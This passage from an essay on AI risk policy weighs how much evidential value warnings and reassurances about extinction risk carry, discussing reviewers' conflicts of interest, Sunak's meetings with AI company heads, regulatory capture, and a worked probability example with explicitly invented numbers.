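Some of the people who warned about the risk had interests too. The British discussion paper does fairly well on evidence because it reports both sides. The UK Government named its outside reviewers, who included Bengio and Paul Christiano, who both take the risk of extinction seriously, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for challenging inflated claims about AI. But they also included William Isaac of Google DeepMind, Sara Hooker of Cohere and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, so the British, like the French, relied on company employees. Their conflict of interest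 was smaller because they were commenting on a paper that did not represent government policy, not deciding how much public money the industry should get.

Lobbying is easier to suspect in Sunak's case. On 24 May 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Downing Street's account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks they discussed. Five months later he warned the public about extinction. As with the match between OpenAI's suggestions and CAISI's new jobs, the evidence is that access came first and similar words followed. It has the same weakness, because the pause letter had been in the news for two months before the meeting and Sunak could have got the idea from the newspapers.

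AI companies may gain from alarm if it leads to rules that keep smaller rivals out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that frontier AI companies could gain great influence over a central regulator, and that such capture need not involve corruption. It adds that AI threatens the incomes of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry. These groups might also want a regulator that slows AI down, and a frightened public would help them get one. *Law Proofing the Future* also warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may expose it to capture.

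All of these are reasons to look closely at a proposed rule, but they don't refute the warnings, just as Cédric O's shares don't refute what he said about hammers.

The same arithmetic applies to warnings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a campaign group founded to warn about extinction would publish a warning with probability 0.98 if the risk were serious and 0.95 if it were not. Its warning should raise an estimate of 10 per cent to only about 10.3 per cent. An alarmed report from the invented body that investigates well would raise the same estimate to about 31 per cent.

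A statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests or inclinations, whether it plays down the risk or warns of it. Uuk and colleagues, some of whom are at the Future of Life Institute, reached a modest verdict on loss of control, which is more reassuring than the same verdict would be from Meta. A call for vigilance in a French plan for AI growth is somewhat more worrying than one from a campaigner.

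The alarmed assessments also overlap. Sunak repeated the extinction statement almost word for word, so his speech adds little to it as evidence. Bengio signed that statement, reviewed the British paper and then chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, which the governments at Bletchley had commissioned. The speech, the paper and the Bletchley summit all came from one government within about a week. Counting them as three separate warnings is the same mistake as counting the French commission and the Paris summit as two separate reassurances.
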